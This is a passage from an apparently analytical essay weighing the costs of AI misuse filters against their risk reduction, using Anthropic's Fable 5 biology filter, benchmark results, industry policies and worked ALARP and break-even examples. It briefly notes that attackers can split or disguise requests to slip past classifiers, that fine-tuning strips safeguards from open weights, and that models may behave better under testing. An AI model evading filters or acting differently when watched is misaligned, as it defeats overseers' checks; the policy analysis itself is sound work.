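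Unverified users depend on the quality of the fallback model. At launch, their flagged biology questions went to Opus 4.8. They now go to Opus 5, which Anthropic considers better at biology but less capable than Fable 5 of the long research tasks that worry the company. Users therefore lose less each time a question is flagged, regardless of any change to the filter. But the fallback may not improve further, because Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 is good enough at biology that the company gave it a filter like Fable 5's, and its flagged questions also go to Opus 5. If the best models keep improving while the fallback stays the same, unverified biologists will fall further behind verified ones.

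The two-tier arrangement has lasted. In September 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). The US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026), and OpenAI has since restricted access to the cyber capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra.

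### What outside testers could measure

Comparing Fable 5's answers with those of the fallback model would show how much a flagged user loses. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that outside testers struggled to make this comparison. The filters flagged many test questions, so a score for "Fable 5" could be partly a score for Opus 4.8. In some tests, the switch appeared only in a separate log, which testers had to search to find out which model had answered. They couldn't test Mythos 5 instead because Anthropic had not released it to the public.

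The safeguards also come with a condition that Anthropic keeps all requests to models of this class for 30 days so it can look for misuse. Because of this, some testers withheld their private questions, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation.

The testers who went ahead had to decide what to do with a refused question. They could count it as a failure or let Opus 4.8 answer it. Vals AI, a testing company, did both:

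| Test | Refusals counted as failures | Refused questions answered by Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index, a mixture of work tasks | 74.92% | 75.14% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 55.56% | 93.18% |

The filters made almost no difference on the general tasks. On the science questions, refusals removed about 38 correct answers in every 100, and the fallback restored them. Someone who only needed an exam answer would therefore have lost a lot from a refusal but probably very little from a fallback, since 93.18% was the second-best score of any model.

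The gap was bigger on longer tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests whether AI systems can complete long pieces of work, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. It passed 22.8% of those it handled itself, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks that the safeguards diverted to it. If Fable 5 would have kept its 7-point lead on the diverted tasks, users lost about 7 successes per 100.

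That estimate is probably too low for biology. The diverted tasks were largely scientific, and Anthropic's own results suggest that its strongest models have their largest lead in science. In blind comparisons of molecular biology hypotheses, its scientists preferred those from Mythos 5 to those from Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Anthropic also says Mythos 5 sped up parts of its drug design work about tenfold, but didn't report how much Opus would have sped up the same work.

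Anthropic also tested how often Fable 5 and Mythos 5 refuse harmless requests, and reported very low rates. Those tests covered topics such as user wellbeing and political bias, so they provide little evidence of how often the models refuse harmless requests from biologists.

### What the figures leave out

A benchmark can show that the weaker model fails more often, but how much a failure matters depends on what the user does next. When a chemist's question falls back from Fable 5 to Opus 5, Anthropic counts one fallback whether she gets a good enough answer, loses ten minutes switching to another company's model, or spends a week on a worse candidate molecule without finding out that Fable 5 would have suggested a better one.

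Safeguards can also cost users money. To discourage coordinated attacks on its filters, Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks before Fable 5 has written anything, then charges separately for the Opus answer. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million tokens (the word fragments used to measure text), a blocked request that included a 100,000-token file would cost about a dollar. Anthropic says it charges this way only in the categories where its filters make the fewest mistakes, but a researcher whose harmless request is blocked in one of those categories still pays for it.

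The most important losses are hard to see. If an AI filter delays a new medicine, the patients it would have helped will never know what they lost, as when a regulator refuses a good drug. But not every blocked question about drug design delays a medicine, since most drug candidates fail anyway.

### The rules developers use

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Under the version in force since 8 July, the company aims to ensure, from the point of view of the whole world, "that the benefits of our models exceed their costs". Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report explaining whether and why it believes that the benefits justify the risks. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision and then inform the board. The board and the Long-Term Benefit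 Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report only when the company relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose the same dangers.

This is close to the rule for medicines and has the same weakness. As the invented joint-pain drug showed, that rule cannot choose among several acceptable doses. Fable 5's benefits might likewise have exceeded its risks with either the June filter or the August one. The policy does not require Anthropic to compare filters or to estimate what legitimate users lose because of them.

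The policy also recommends a rule for the whole industry that does not take benefits into account. For the most serious biological weapons, for instance, a developer should make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to this standard alone, because if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. For its own decisions, it therefore weighs benefits against risks.

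OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe harms, is closer to such a limit. Its test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI could fully minimise that risk only by switching the model off, so the word "sufficiently" determines how far it must go. British safety law at least names the sacrifice that a company may weigh against the risk, whereas "sufficiently" doesn't specify what may be weighed. Staff who thought a filter was ruining the model could decide that a looser one was sufficient, and lost usefulness would affect the decision without anyone having to write it down.

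### The government's part

The voluntary review under the June 2026 executive order has no rule for weighing a model's benefits against its risks. Anthropic has promised officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, with staff to help them run their own tests. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation have already tested Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, before and after the July change, and Anthropic reports that the researchers found the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

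Officials who test whether a safeguard can be broken will learn little about whether it blocks too much, because a filter that refused every request would pass. American drug law guards against overblocking by limiting the burden that the FDA's controls may place on patients' access. Anthropic's commitments to the government include no similar limit on the burden its safeguards may place on biologists.

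The same gap exists in a scheme that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to judge how serious a newly found way past a safeguard is. It would score how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would take and how easily others could find the technique. The Amazon report would presumably have scored low on the first measure, which might have prevented the suspension. The draft has no score for how much a repair would reduce the model's usefulness to honest users, although the repair in July made Fable 5 worse at routine coding.

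The government also has powers beyond the voluntary review. Ten days after Trump signed the order, which authorised no licensing, export controls took Fable 5 off the market as completely as a refused licence would have. Anthropic's account gives no sign that officials estimated what users would lose. The company has since called for strong regulation with a durable and transparent process, which would presumably make officials explain such decisions.

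For now, the developer mostly weighs the loss itself, with no independent judge, and relies on users to report filters that are too strict. Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests, and says the reports help it narrow the filters. These reports come from people who tried Fable 5, noticed the block and complained. If a biologist reads on the help page that the model is not recommended for her work and never tries it, she has no blocked request to report.

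## Where does the medical model not fit frontier AI?

Benefit-risk assessment works in medicine partly because most patients who run a drug's risk also stand to benefit from it, the company names the condition and the patients in advance, regulators have seen most kinds of harm before, and reviewers outside the company check the evidence. Frontier AI falls short on all four, to varying degrees.

### Harm to people who gained nothing

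A patient who takes clozapine risks a dangerous infection in return for relief from her delusions. If someone used an AI model to help build a biological weapon, most of the victims would have gained nothing from the model and would not have agreed to the risk. Everyday uses can also put people at risk without their agreement or any benefit to them. The AI Now Institute points out that employers, banks and police forces use AI systems on people with less power, who often don't know about it and may have no way to seek redress.

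This objection is not decisive, because medicines regulators count harm to people other than patients for some products. When the FDA reviews a vaccine or another drug for an infectious disease, it considers the risk of spreading the disease. For controlled substances, it considers misuse and accidental exposure among patients and others. Its 2019 draft guidance on opioid painkillers lists the risks of misuse, abuse, addiction, accidental exposure and overdose "for both patients and others". Congress had already recognised, in a 2018 law, that the FDA may count the risks of misuse when it approves or withdraws such a drug.

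Opioids are a close parallel to AI misuse. Suppose a new opioid would give 100,000 patients better pain relief each year, but stolen or resold pills would kill 40 people who were never prescribed it. A regulator who considered only patients would approve the drug, while one who counted everyone might require a tablet that is harder to crush and inject, even if it relieved pain more slowly. Honest patients would then wait longer for relief to protect strangers, much as honest biologists put up with an AI model's misuse filter.

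The opioid approach weighs strangers' deaths against patients' relief, so enough relief can outweigh the deaths, even though only the patients chose the drug. British safety law accounts for this difference by setting a stricter limit on risks that others impose on the public. A developer could similarly give extra weight to harm to non-users, but medicine has no agreed figure for that weight.

Drug restrictions also mostly work within one country. Carpenter and Ezell think AI risks could cross borders so easily that international agreement on rules would matter far more than it does for medicines. If a foreign company released a model as capable as Fable 5 without a biology filter, Anthropic's filter would stop few determined attackers, but honest users of Fable 5 would lose as much as before.

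Counting third parties does not always favour stricter safeguards. If a filter stops a biologist from finding a medicine, the patients who would have taken it are third parties too, and they have no more say in how strict the filter is than the potential victims of an attack.

### Could the public stand in for patients?

If a model puts everyone at risk, a regulator could in principle ask everyone what risk they would accept. A survey reported by Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, comes fairly close to this. Half of its 933 Australian respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer, according to *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026). The technical report dates from November 2025, according to *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap*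 (University of Queensland, 2026), so the answers predate Mythos Preview and Fable 5.

The question resembles the threshold technique that researchers use with patients. If half refuse at 1%, the typical maximum acceptable risk for that very large benefit is around 1%. Another question was about delay, which is one form of capability loss, and 80% of respondents would support holding back advanced AI for ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.

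The survey didn't cover much smaller changes in risk, and people may not value small changes in proportion to large ones. Ten years for 4.5 percentage points works out at about eight days for each hundredth of a point, but that doesn't establish that a safeguard that lowered the risk by a hundredth of a point would justify an eight-day delay. The FDA generally rejects conclusions about levels of risk that a preference study did not include, and the same caution makes sense here.

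The survey also produced answers that are hard to reconcile. Noetel reports that 94% of respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight. Unless many people were undecided about the 1% risk, at least four in ten respondents must have both demanded aviation's standard and accepted a 1% chance of catastrophe. These answers can be consistent, because respondents accepted the larger risk only in return for an enormous benefit. But the two figures differ by a factor of 300,000, so a regulator's limit would depend heavily on which question it relied on.

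Most other surveys cover policy, not how much risk is acceptable. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely American voters, who preferred a formal review of AI models, like the review of new drugs, to a lighter approach by 68% to 20%. They also preferred required review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. These answers show wide support for an outside check, but they don't show which models voters think reviewers should approve.

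People's answers in the poll also depended on the alternative. 57% of voters wanted to ban a local data centre when the only other choice was one with no AI rules, but only 38% did when the other choice was one with safeguards. Respondents to a survey about the risks of AI would likewise need to know what they would get if they refused.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, used separate sets of questions to measure views of AI's benefits and risks, because someone might rate both highly. This is a sensible way to study attitudes to AI, but someone can agree that AI could threaten humanity and that it could do a lot of good without showing how much of the good they would give up to reduce the threat.

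When patients disagree about a device, the FDA can approve it and let the cautious ones decline. People cannot individually decline a risk such as a pandemic, and even a perfect survey could not give consent on behalf of those who refused. The FDA treats a device's risk as unreasonable only if no set of reasonable patients would accept it. Applied to AI, this test would let the people most willing to take risks decide for everyone else. Surveys could help a legislature set a limit on the risk that society will run, as other evidence of public opinion does, but they cannot play the part that patient preferences play in medicine.

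### A product without an indication

A regulator that approves products has to know what the product is. Carpenter and Ezell explain that in medicine the product is the molecule, and the law defines when a molecule counts as new. Because every patient takes the same molecule, reviewers can combine the experience of thousands of patients.

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that AI has an equivalent. There is no agreed measure of which systems are dangerous enough to need review, and critics have called the definitions in existing laws both too broad and too narrow. Customers can also train a model further on their own data or connect it to software tools, and either step can change how dangerous it is. If a hospital, a bank and a hobbyist each adapt the same model, an accident at the bank may be a poor guide to what will happen at the hospital. It is also unclear whether a model built almost exactly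 like an old one should count as new.

A general-purpose model also has no dose and no defined group of users. People ask Fable 5 to fix software, explain a contract or plan a lesson. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an article in the newsletter Out of Control that replied to Hassett's remark about drugs, objects that AI models are not pills designed and tested for a specific use. It argues that an approval process would hold back a huge number of safe and valuable uses because of a few dangerous ones.

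The best reply is that a developer can treat each restricted domain, such as biology, as a separate indication instead of judging the model as a whole. Regulators judge captopril separately for high blood pressure and for heart failure. Similarly, a developer could decide that Fable 5 should answer the public's questions about blood tests but help only verified laboratories with virology. Anthropic's arrangements since August 2026 look much like this.

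The medical model works well for deciding on a filter. The developer knows which requests the filter affects, can find out who sends them, and can compare the AI model's answers with the fallback's. The medical model also shows that "biology" is too broad an indication, since a patient who asks about cholesterol and a chemist who asks about toxins differ in what they could gain and in the harm they could do.

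But the boundaries of a domain are much less secure than those of a disease. A doctor can examine a patient, but a classifier has only the text of the request, and an attacker can disguise a question or split it into harmless-looking parts. Medicine has a milder version of this problem when people fake pain to get opioids. The developer may also benefit from drawing the boundaries generously. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may game classification schemes to avoid regulation, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

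Abilities in different domains can also combine. A model that writes excellent software might help someone run the programs that biologists use to design molecules, even if it refuses every question about biology. An attacker could also use several models that had each passed their own assessment. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a report for a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that testing models one at a time may therefore make the danger look smaller than it is. Other dangers don't belong to any domain, since a model that worked against its operators' wishes could do so during any task, including routine ones such as booking a flight.

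Restricting a model to one domain also does little unless the developer controls how people use it. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. Raman and colleagues note that developers cannot take such a model back, and that users can remove its safeguards with a little further training. Doctors can prescribe a drug outside its indication, but they are trained and licensed, and patients can sue them. AI has few comparable professions between the product and the user.

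### Catastrophes that have never happened

The FDA generally leaves out the theoretical risks of a device. Applied strictly to AI, that rule would exclude the main reason for the biology filter, since no catastrophe of that kind has happened. Experience also can't show that the risk is negligible. By the rule of three, ruling out an annual rate of one in a million at 95% confidence would take about three million years without a catastrophe. Five years without one would rule out only rates above about 45% a year.

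Counting several developers together helps a little. Ten companies that each released models for five years without a catastrophe would provide 50 company-years of experience, enough to rule out rates above about 6% a year for each company. But the companies build similar models, so a weakness in one may exist in all of them, and an attacker would choose the company with the weakest safeguards. Their models also change so fast that last year's good record may not apply to this year's model.

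One argument for the medical approach is that the FDA acts on good laboratory evidence without waiting for injuries, and AI has laboratory tests too. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a dangerous task, or a harmless substitute for one, with a model's help and with only the internet. A large difference would be valid evidence that the danger was more than theoretical. But such a study cannot show how many people would attempt an attack, or how often they would succeed.

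Under Knightian uncertainty, people cannot put probabilities on the harms. Carpenter and Ezell see a deeper problem with frontier AI, which they call deep ambiguity, where people cannot even list the harms. They also describe the "Lucretius problem", the writer Nassim Taleb's name for the habit of assuming that nothing worse can happen than what has already happened.

Testing cannot remove deep ambiguity, because testers look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, with the stress tests that financial institutions underwent before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An AI model may also behave better during a test than in ordinary use, a problem that does not arise when measuring a drug's effect on liver enzymes.

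Some researchers ask people for probabilities instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey that asked AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records at predicting events) how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the judgements of more than 270 experts on how severe various AI harms could be between 2025 and 2030. A decision needs some estimate, and these are probably better than one company's guess. But nobody can test them the way drugs are tested in trials, and superforecasters earned their records by predicting events more common than the collapse of civilisation.

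The estimates also vary enough to change decisions. Noetel reports forecasts of catastrophic AI risk by 2100 ranging from 2% to 12%. Suppose a filter would remove one-thousandth of that risk, and the developer judged the loss to honest users to be as bad as 0.01 percentage points of catastrophic risk. If the risk is 12%, the filter would remove 0.012 points and be just worth using. If the risk is 2%, it would remove 0.002 points, a fifth of what would justify the loss.

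Ziosi and colleagues consider ordinary cost-benefit analysis a poor tool for such cases because it handles deep uncertainty and harms that nobody can quantify badly. They mention an alternative called robust decision making, which planners use for climate risks. Planners test each option against many plausible futures and favour one that performs tolerably in most of them over one that performs best in the most likely future. Ziosi and colleagues add that the method's suitability for frontier AI is largely untested.

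Very large harms are hard to weigh against benefits even when everyone agrees on their probability. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who chooses for all of society. The planner would give up a substantial share of all consumption to avoid an extinction risk that looks almost negligible, especially if the planner is patient and expects AI to bring fast growth. That reasoning would justify almost any filter, even one that permanently blocked every biology question.

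Carpenter and Ezell warn against decision rules of this sort. They argue that being able to imagine the end of the world does not justify the most restrictive response, and that anyone who imagines the worst case should also consider how people would best respond to it. If someone released an engineered virus, scientists would work on tests, treatments and vaccines, and some would want help from the best available model. An overly broad biology filter could therefore weaken the response to the kind of disaster it was meant to prevent.

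### Limits that no benefit can buy off

Another approach is to set a limit on risk in advance and hold every developer to it, whatever benefits its model would bring. Aviation does this. Ziosi and colleagues explain that under American rules, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they adequately reduced it.

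Raman and colleagues argue for limits of this kind mainly because society cannot safely learn from mistakes when one mistake could be a catastrophe. Regulators could bring clozapine back with blood tests after the deaths in Finland, but they could not recall an engineered virus. The researchers call for "good, not perfect" limits, set cautiously now with a margin of safety instead of precisely later. For a model whose weights a developer plans to publish, for instance, they suggest a limit about halfway to the abilities of a human expert.

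A fixed limit on risk would also remove an incentive to exaggerate benefits, because no predicted benefit could justify exceeding the limit. Under the medical method, if enough benefit can justify any risk, a developer with a dangerous model has an incentive to predict that it will cure cancer. Nobody could disprove that prediction before release, and most of the people at risk would not have agreed to accept that risk in exchange for the benefit.

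It would also stop risk from creeping upwards. AI developers often judge a new model by the danger it adds to what is already available. If each release is allowed to be 10% more dangerous than the last, the tenth could be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the starting model. Ziosi and colleagues report that other researchers have compared this to a frog in slowly heating water.

It is hard to show that a model is within the limit. Checking an aircraft directly for a one-in-a-billion failure would take three billion hours, so engineers calculate the rate from parts they can test. If a plane has three independent systems and each fails once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

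A developer could try to estimate the risk of an attack by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. In an invented example, there is a 1% chance each year that a capable group tries to misuse the model, a 1% chance that it gets past the filter, and a 1% chance that it can turn the answers into a weapon, which gives an annual risk of one in a million. But a group clever enough to defeat the filter is probably also better than average in the laboratory. If its chance of making the weapon is 20%, the annual risk is 1 in 50,000. The developer cannot test any of these figures as an engineer tests a pump, because they depend on people who adapt.

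AI companies therefore mostly use capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do and not on how likely harm is. Testers can check these thresholds. But according to Ziosi and colleagues, the thresholds often leave out circumstances such as who the likely attackers are, which makes it harder for a company to explain why a given capability needs a particular safeguard and not a looser or tighter one.

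Raman and colleagues would go further and set some limits without counting safeguards, because they think people can get around practically all of them. If the underlying model were tested without its filter, no filter could make a failing model acceptable, and a passing model would not need one to pass. Meeting these limits would then involve no trade-off between a filter's protection and the capability lost to it. Their argument is more persuasive for models that anyone can download than for Fable 5, where Anthropic can update a filter or cut off a user. A safeguard that stops most attackers still has some value, as clozapine's blood tests do even though they do not prevent every death.

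Setting a fixed limit also requires weighing benefits against risks. Regulators could have set the limit for aircraft failures at zero by grounding every plane, but they chose one in a billion because people want to fly. A fixed limit has the advantage that regulators made this choice in public, for all manufacturers, when no particular company was waiting for permission to sell. However, it doesn't determine which safeguard to use among those that meet it. If two biology filters both keep a model within the limit, and one blocks three times as many honest researchers, someone still has to compare them.

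### Who proves the benefit

A drug company has to convince the FDA that its product works. The agency's reviewers analyse the company's data, and the AI Now Institute notes that they sometimes reach different conclusions. AI developers estimate both the benefits and the risks of their models, and nobody has the job of checking their assessment.

The institute wrote in 2024 that AI policy had focused on risk and paid too little attention to whether AI systems worked. It saw no clear evidence of specific benefits that could be weighed against AI's harms. Companies that make general-purpose systems seldom make claims precise enough to test, and a system that does well under controlled conditions may fail in real use. Developers have published more since then, but figures such as Anthropic's for drug design are companies' reports on their own products.

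This gap affects the loss from a safeguard as well as the case for release, because the loss is whatever benefit the model would have provided. Suppose a biologist has 100 hours of work. If Fable 5 would have doubled her speed, she loses 50 hours when a filter blocks it. If it would have made her 10% faster, she loses about 9. A developer has an incentive to believe the larger estimate when it wants to release a model and the smaller one when it wants to defend its filter, and it may want to do both in the same month.

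One can fairly argue that AI needs less proof of benefit than medicine does. A programmer can see within minutes whether the model's code runs, while a patient who takes a pill to prevent strokes will never know whether it worked. People who keep paying for a model probably get something from it. This argument is convincing for programming and much office work. It is weakest for medical advice and drug research, where a wrong answer may look as good as a right one for years, and where a biology filter removes the most capability.

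Outsiders could check a developer's figures without having the power to stop a release, but at the moment they would struggle to do it well. Carpenter and Ezell describe developers as reluctant to share information and inconsistent in what they disclose, and some may not write down the details of their internal tests. A drug company has a strong incentive to be open because it will soon need the same regulator to approve its next product, whereas an AI developer that disappoints an outside reviewer may never have to face that reviewer again.

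That could change, as it did in medicine. Carpenter and Ezell note that the 1906 US food and drug law only let the government inspect and remove medicines already on sale. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962. They suggest that looser AI rules, such as a duty to report incidents, could help regulators learn what to measure, but they acknowledge that the worst harms might come before regulators have learned it. They think the lack of established warning signs for catastrophe is perhaps the biggest obstacle to copying the FDA, because medicine relies on large samples and well-defined risks.

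### The case that an outside judge would do harm

The AI Policy Institute reports that 62% of voters in the June 2026 poll preferred safety standards led by the government, while 24% preferred standards led by companies. Out of Control argues that the majority would regret their choice. Its main example is the heart drug propranolol, which the FDA first approved in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it. The FDA then took years to approve it for high blood pressure. The article cites estimates that delays to this and similar drugs caused thousands of deaths a year.

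Like the economists who think regulators are too cautious, the article blames regulators' incentives for this caution, because hardly anyone notices the "invisible graveyard" of patients who died waiting. It argues that the same caution with AI would do more harm, because delaying a general-purpose model would hold back medicine, security and business at once. It also notes that developing a drug takes 10 to 15 years, while an AI model may be out of date in 10 to 15 months.

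The difference in timescales weakens the medical model less than it seems to. Carpenter and Ezell note that the main cost of drug regulation comes from the trials that companies must run beforehand, not from the agency's decision, and testers can put thousands of questions to an AI model in a day. But each week of delay matters more for a model with a short life. If a model is current for ten months, a 30-day review takes up a tenth of that time, and the 90 days in earlier drafts of the June 2026 executive order would have taken nearly a third. Users would still have the previous model during the review, so they would lose only the improvement.

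The article also counts the people who died because of delays but not those saved by refusals. In the early 1960s, the FDA held back thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. Judging the agency fairly requires both numbers, and the same is true of an AI filter.

The article's best point is that any review of a model's safety must take account of the benefits people lose while they wait. That is a strong argument against Hassett's standard of "proven safe", but a much weaker one against benefit-risk assessment, which requires reviewers to count those benefits. Officials who tested only whether safeguards could be broken would make the mistake the article describes. They would be less likely to make it if they also had to estimate what honest users lose.

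The article's objection about competition is harder to answer. Start-ups and university laboratories cannot afford the lawyers and compliance staff that large companies can. Carpenter and Ezell agree that small organisations would find it harder to meet demanding requirements, and add that approval regulation may work best in an industry with only a few firms, because the regulator can keep track of them. So an AI regulator may be most effective in the kind of concentrated industry that its opponents fear it would create. An outside reviewer who checked developers' estimates after release would not delay anyone, and could start with the few companies that have the most capable models.

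## What would an assessment of one AI safeguard look like?

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is very good at biology and has to decide how strict its filter should be. This case is invented, and its numbers are meant to make the arithmetic easy to follow. They are not estimates for Fable 5 or any other real model.

Legitimate users send the model 10 million biology requests a year. When the filter flags one, a weaker model answers it, which costs the user £2 on average in lost time or a worse result. For someone whose time is worth £30 an hour, £2 is equivalent to four minutes. The developer values the harm from a biological catastrophe at £100 billion and is considering three options.

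Option A is a broad block that sends 90% of the legitimate requests to the weaker model. Option B is a narrower filter that sends 13.5%, assuming it cuts A's fallbacks by 85%, the reduction Anthropic reported for Fable 5. Option C keeps B's filter but gives verified researchers the full model, so only 5% of legitimate requests get a weaker answer. Verification costs the developer £1 million a year. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a real scheme of this kind, which had enrolled its first life scientists when Fable 5.1 came out in September 2026, though only a set of American organisations could use the less restricted model then.

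### The effects table

An assessor could begin with an effects table, the EMA's format for showing each option's results side by side. In the version below, the last column rates the evidence a developer would probably have.

| Effect, per year | A: broad block | B: narrower filter | C: B plus vetted access | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests that get a weaker answer | 9 million | 1.35 million | 0.5 million | Fairly strong. The developer can count fallbacks, but someone has to judge which requests were legitimate. |
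| Average loss per request | £2 | £2 | £2 | Weak. Few people have compared both models' answers to the same requests, and the average may differ between options. |
| Total loss to users | £18 million | £2.7 million | £1 million | No stronger than the loss per request. |
| Extra running cost | None | None | £1 million | Strong. It comes from the developer's accounts. |
| Who bears the loss | Almost everyone who asks about biology | Mostly researchers | Researchers who cannot get verified | Moderate. Users complain about blocks, but those who gave up on the model do not. |
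| Probability of a catastrophe | Probably lowest | Unknown | Probably slightly higher than B | Very weak. It rests on tests of the filter and expert judgement. |

The most important row has no numbers. The developer could ask experts to estimate them, but their answers might differ by a factor of 100. It is easier to calculate how much the probability would have to change to justify each option's drawbacks.

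### The break-even risk

A stricter filter reduces expected harm and increases the loss to users, so its net benefit is:

Net benefit = (fall in yearly probability × harm) − extra loss

The two sides balance when the net benefit is zero, which gives the break-even risk:

Break-even fall in probability = extra loss ÷ harm

Moving from B to A costs users an extra £15.3 million a year (£18 million − £2.7 million). Dividing that by £100 billion gives 0.000153, so A is worth the extra cost only if it cuts the yearly probability of a catastrophe by more than 1.53 in 10,000 compared with B.

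The British Treasury calls this kind of figure a switching value. Its guide to appraising government proposals, *The Green Book 2026* (2026), tells officials to calculate switching values at least for their preferred option. They can also use one when nobody can price a benefit, by working out how large the benefit would have to be and explaining whether past evidence makes that likely. There is little past evidence on biological catastrophes, but the figure still makes the question easier, because the assessor needs to know only whether the difference between A and B is above or below 1.53 in 10,000.

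That is sometimes enough to show that A fails the test, because a filter cannot remove more risk than there is. If the assessor is confident that the model with filter B adds less than 1.53 in 10,000 to the yearly risk, A fails even if it would stop every attack.

The same formula works for C, the looser option. C costs £1 million in lost work and £1 million to run, which is £0.7 million less than B, but it probably adds some risk because a verified researcher might be dishonest or have an account stolen. C has a higher net benefit than B if it adds less than 7 in a million (£0.7 million divided by £100 billion) to the yearly probability. This threshold is small because, on these numbers, vetted access saves very little money.

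### Where ALARP gives a different answer

With a disproportion factor of 10, and if lost capability counts as a sacrifice, ALARP requires the developer to choose A unless the extra loss is more than ten times the expected harm it prevents:

Fall in probability at which A becomes compulsory = extra loss ÷ (factor × harm)

That is £15.3 million ÷ £1 trillion, or 1.53 in 100,000.

| Cut in yearly risk from choosing A over B | Net-benefit test | ALARP with a factor of 10 |
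|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.53 in 100,000 | Choose B | B is allowed |
| Between 1.53 in 100,000 and 1.53 in 10,000 | Choose B | A is compulsory |
| More than 1.53 in 10,000 | Choose A | A is compulsory |

Suppose A would cut the risk by 1 in 10,000. It would prevent £10 million of expected harm a year and cost users £15.3 million. Judged by net benefit, the developer should keep B, because the loss is 1.53 times the harm prevented. Under ALARP the developer has to adopt A, because a loss of that size is far from grossly disproportionate.

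ALARP is also stricter about C. Refusing vetted access is a safety measure with a sacrifice of £0.7 million, so the developer would have to refuse if vetted access added at least 7 in 10 million to the yearly risk, an increase so small that very few people could estimate it.

All of this depends on counting the users' loss, and most of it might not count under the usual British approach. HSE tells companies to include only the costs they bear themselves, not those that fall on others, such as members of the public. A factory that slows its machines for safety bears the loss itself, but when a filter wastes a biologist's afternoon, the developer loses only whatever she would have paid.

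If the developer lost 10p in revenue for every £1 that users lost, its sacrifice in moving from B to A would be £1.53 million. ALARP would then make A compulsory at 1.53 in a million, a hundredth of the net-benefit figure. If users had no alternative and kept paying, the developer would lose nothing, and ALARP would require A for any reduction in risk. An assessor who wants to use ALARP for AI safeguards therefore has to change the British rule to include users' losses.

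HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as a complete ALARP case, and a company cannot use one to justify an intolerable risk. If the risk with filter B were already intolerable, the £15.3 million would not justify using it.

### Which assumptions decide the result

HSE expects a company to vary its assumptions before it uses figures like these to reject a safety measure. In the table below, one assumption changes at a time. Each threshold is a change in the yearly probability of a catastrophe, in chances per million.

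| Assumption | Net benefit favours A over B if A cuts the risk by more than | ALARP requires A if it cuts the risk by at least | Net benefit favours C over B if C adds less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case: £2, £100 billion, factor of 10 | 153 | 15.3 | 7 |
| A weaker answer costs £0.50 | 38 | 3.8 | C loses even if it adds no risk |
| A weaker answer costs £20 | 1,530 | 153 | 160 |
| A weaker answer costs £10 on requests that B flags and 59p on the others | 45 | 4.5 | 75 |
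| A catastrophe costs £3.3 trillion | 4.6 | 0.46 | 0.2 |
| The disproportion factor is 2 | 153 | 77 | 7 |

The monetary value assigned to the catastrophe matters most. At HSE's 2003 figure of £1,336,800 for preventing a death, £100 billion corresponds to about 75,000 deaths, which is low for a pandemic. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the risk of one person or a very small group starting an epidemic with an engineered virus. His central estimate is 2.5 million deaths if such an attack starts an epidemic, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. At HSE's figure, 2.5 million deaths come to £3.3 trillion, and even 100,000 deaths come to about £134 billion.

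With a harm of £3.3 trillion, A passes the net-benefit test if it cuts the risk by 4.6 in a million. This threshold is stricter than the ALARP one in the original case. In the formula, multiplying the factor by ten has the same effect as multiplying the harm by ten. Two assessors arguing over whether to use ALARP or net benefit may therefore disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be, and they would do better to discuss that directly.

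The disproportion factor is a choice about how far to favour safety, so evidence couldn't show it was wrong, as it could for the £2 or the £100 billion. The developer has to choose the factor before seeing the result, or it could pick whichever one allows the filter it wanted.

### The trouble with an average

A loss of £2 per request is an average over very different people. A narrower filter like Fable 5's still flags research questions, where the weaker answer probably loses the most value.

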